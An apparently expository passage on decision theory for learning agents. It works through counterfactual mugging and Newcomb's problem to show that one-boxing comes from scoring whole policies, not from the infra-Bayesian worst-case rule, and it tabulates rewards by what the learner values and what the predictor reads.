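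The fourth question matters in counterfactual mugging. A learner that counts only the current round and chooses after the coin has landed learns to refuse. If it chooses between "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked" before the toss, and the predictor foresees the choice, it learns to pay. But if the predictor knows only the probability p of choosing to pay, the two options average, with Nesov's stakes,

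pay if asked: p × $5,000 − $50

refuse if asked: p × $5,000

and the learner refuses again. Choosing before the observation helps only if the predictor can foresee the choice.

A different kind of learner assigns values to whole policies. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* scores each policy by its expected reward in the worst environment it considers possible. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. A predictor with accuracy α reads the probability p of taking one box, and fills the opaque box with probability (2α − 1) × p + (1 − α). Moving from always taking both boxes to always taking one therefore changes the average reward by

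10 × (2α − 1) − 1

which is positive if α is above 0.55. Above that accuracy the agent takes one box, although the predictor never sees the draw. A learner that assigned values to acts would find both boxes worth $1 more at every p. With a perfect predictor it would earn $1 a round, compared with $10 for the agent that scores policies.

The paper credits this success to infra-Bayesian decision theory, but the worst-case rule does not contribute to it. The agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so only one environment is possible and the worst case equals the ordinary expected value. The agent takes one box because it scores policies, and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that scored policies would do the same.

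Scoring policies also has to match what the predictor reads. With Bell and colleagues' prizes of 10 and 5, and with exploration that continues but becomes rare, the possible results are:

| What the learner assigns values to | What the predictor reads | Where the learner can settle | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | The probability of each act | Both boxes | 5 |
| Acts | The act itself | One box | 10 |
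| Policies | The policy in use | One box | 10 |
| Policies | Only the probability of each policy | Both boxes | 5 |

In the last row, the learner picks at random between "always take one box" and "always take both", and the predictor can't see which it picked. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full under either policy, so taking both boxes averages 5 more.
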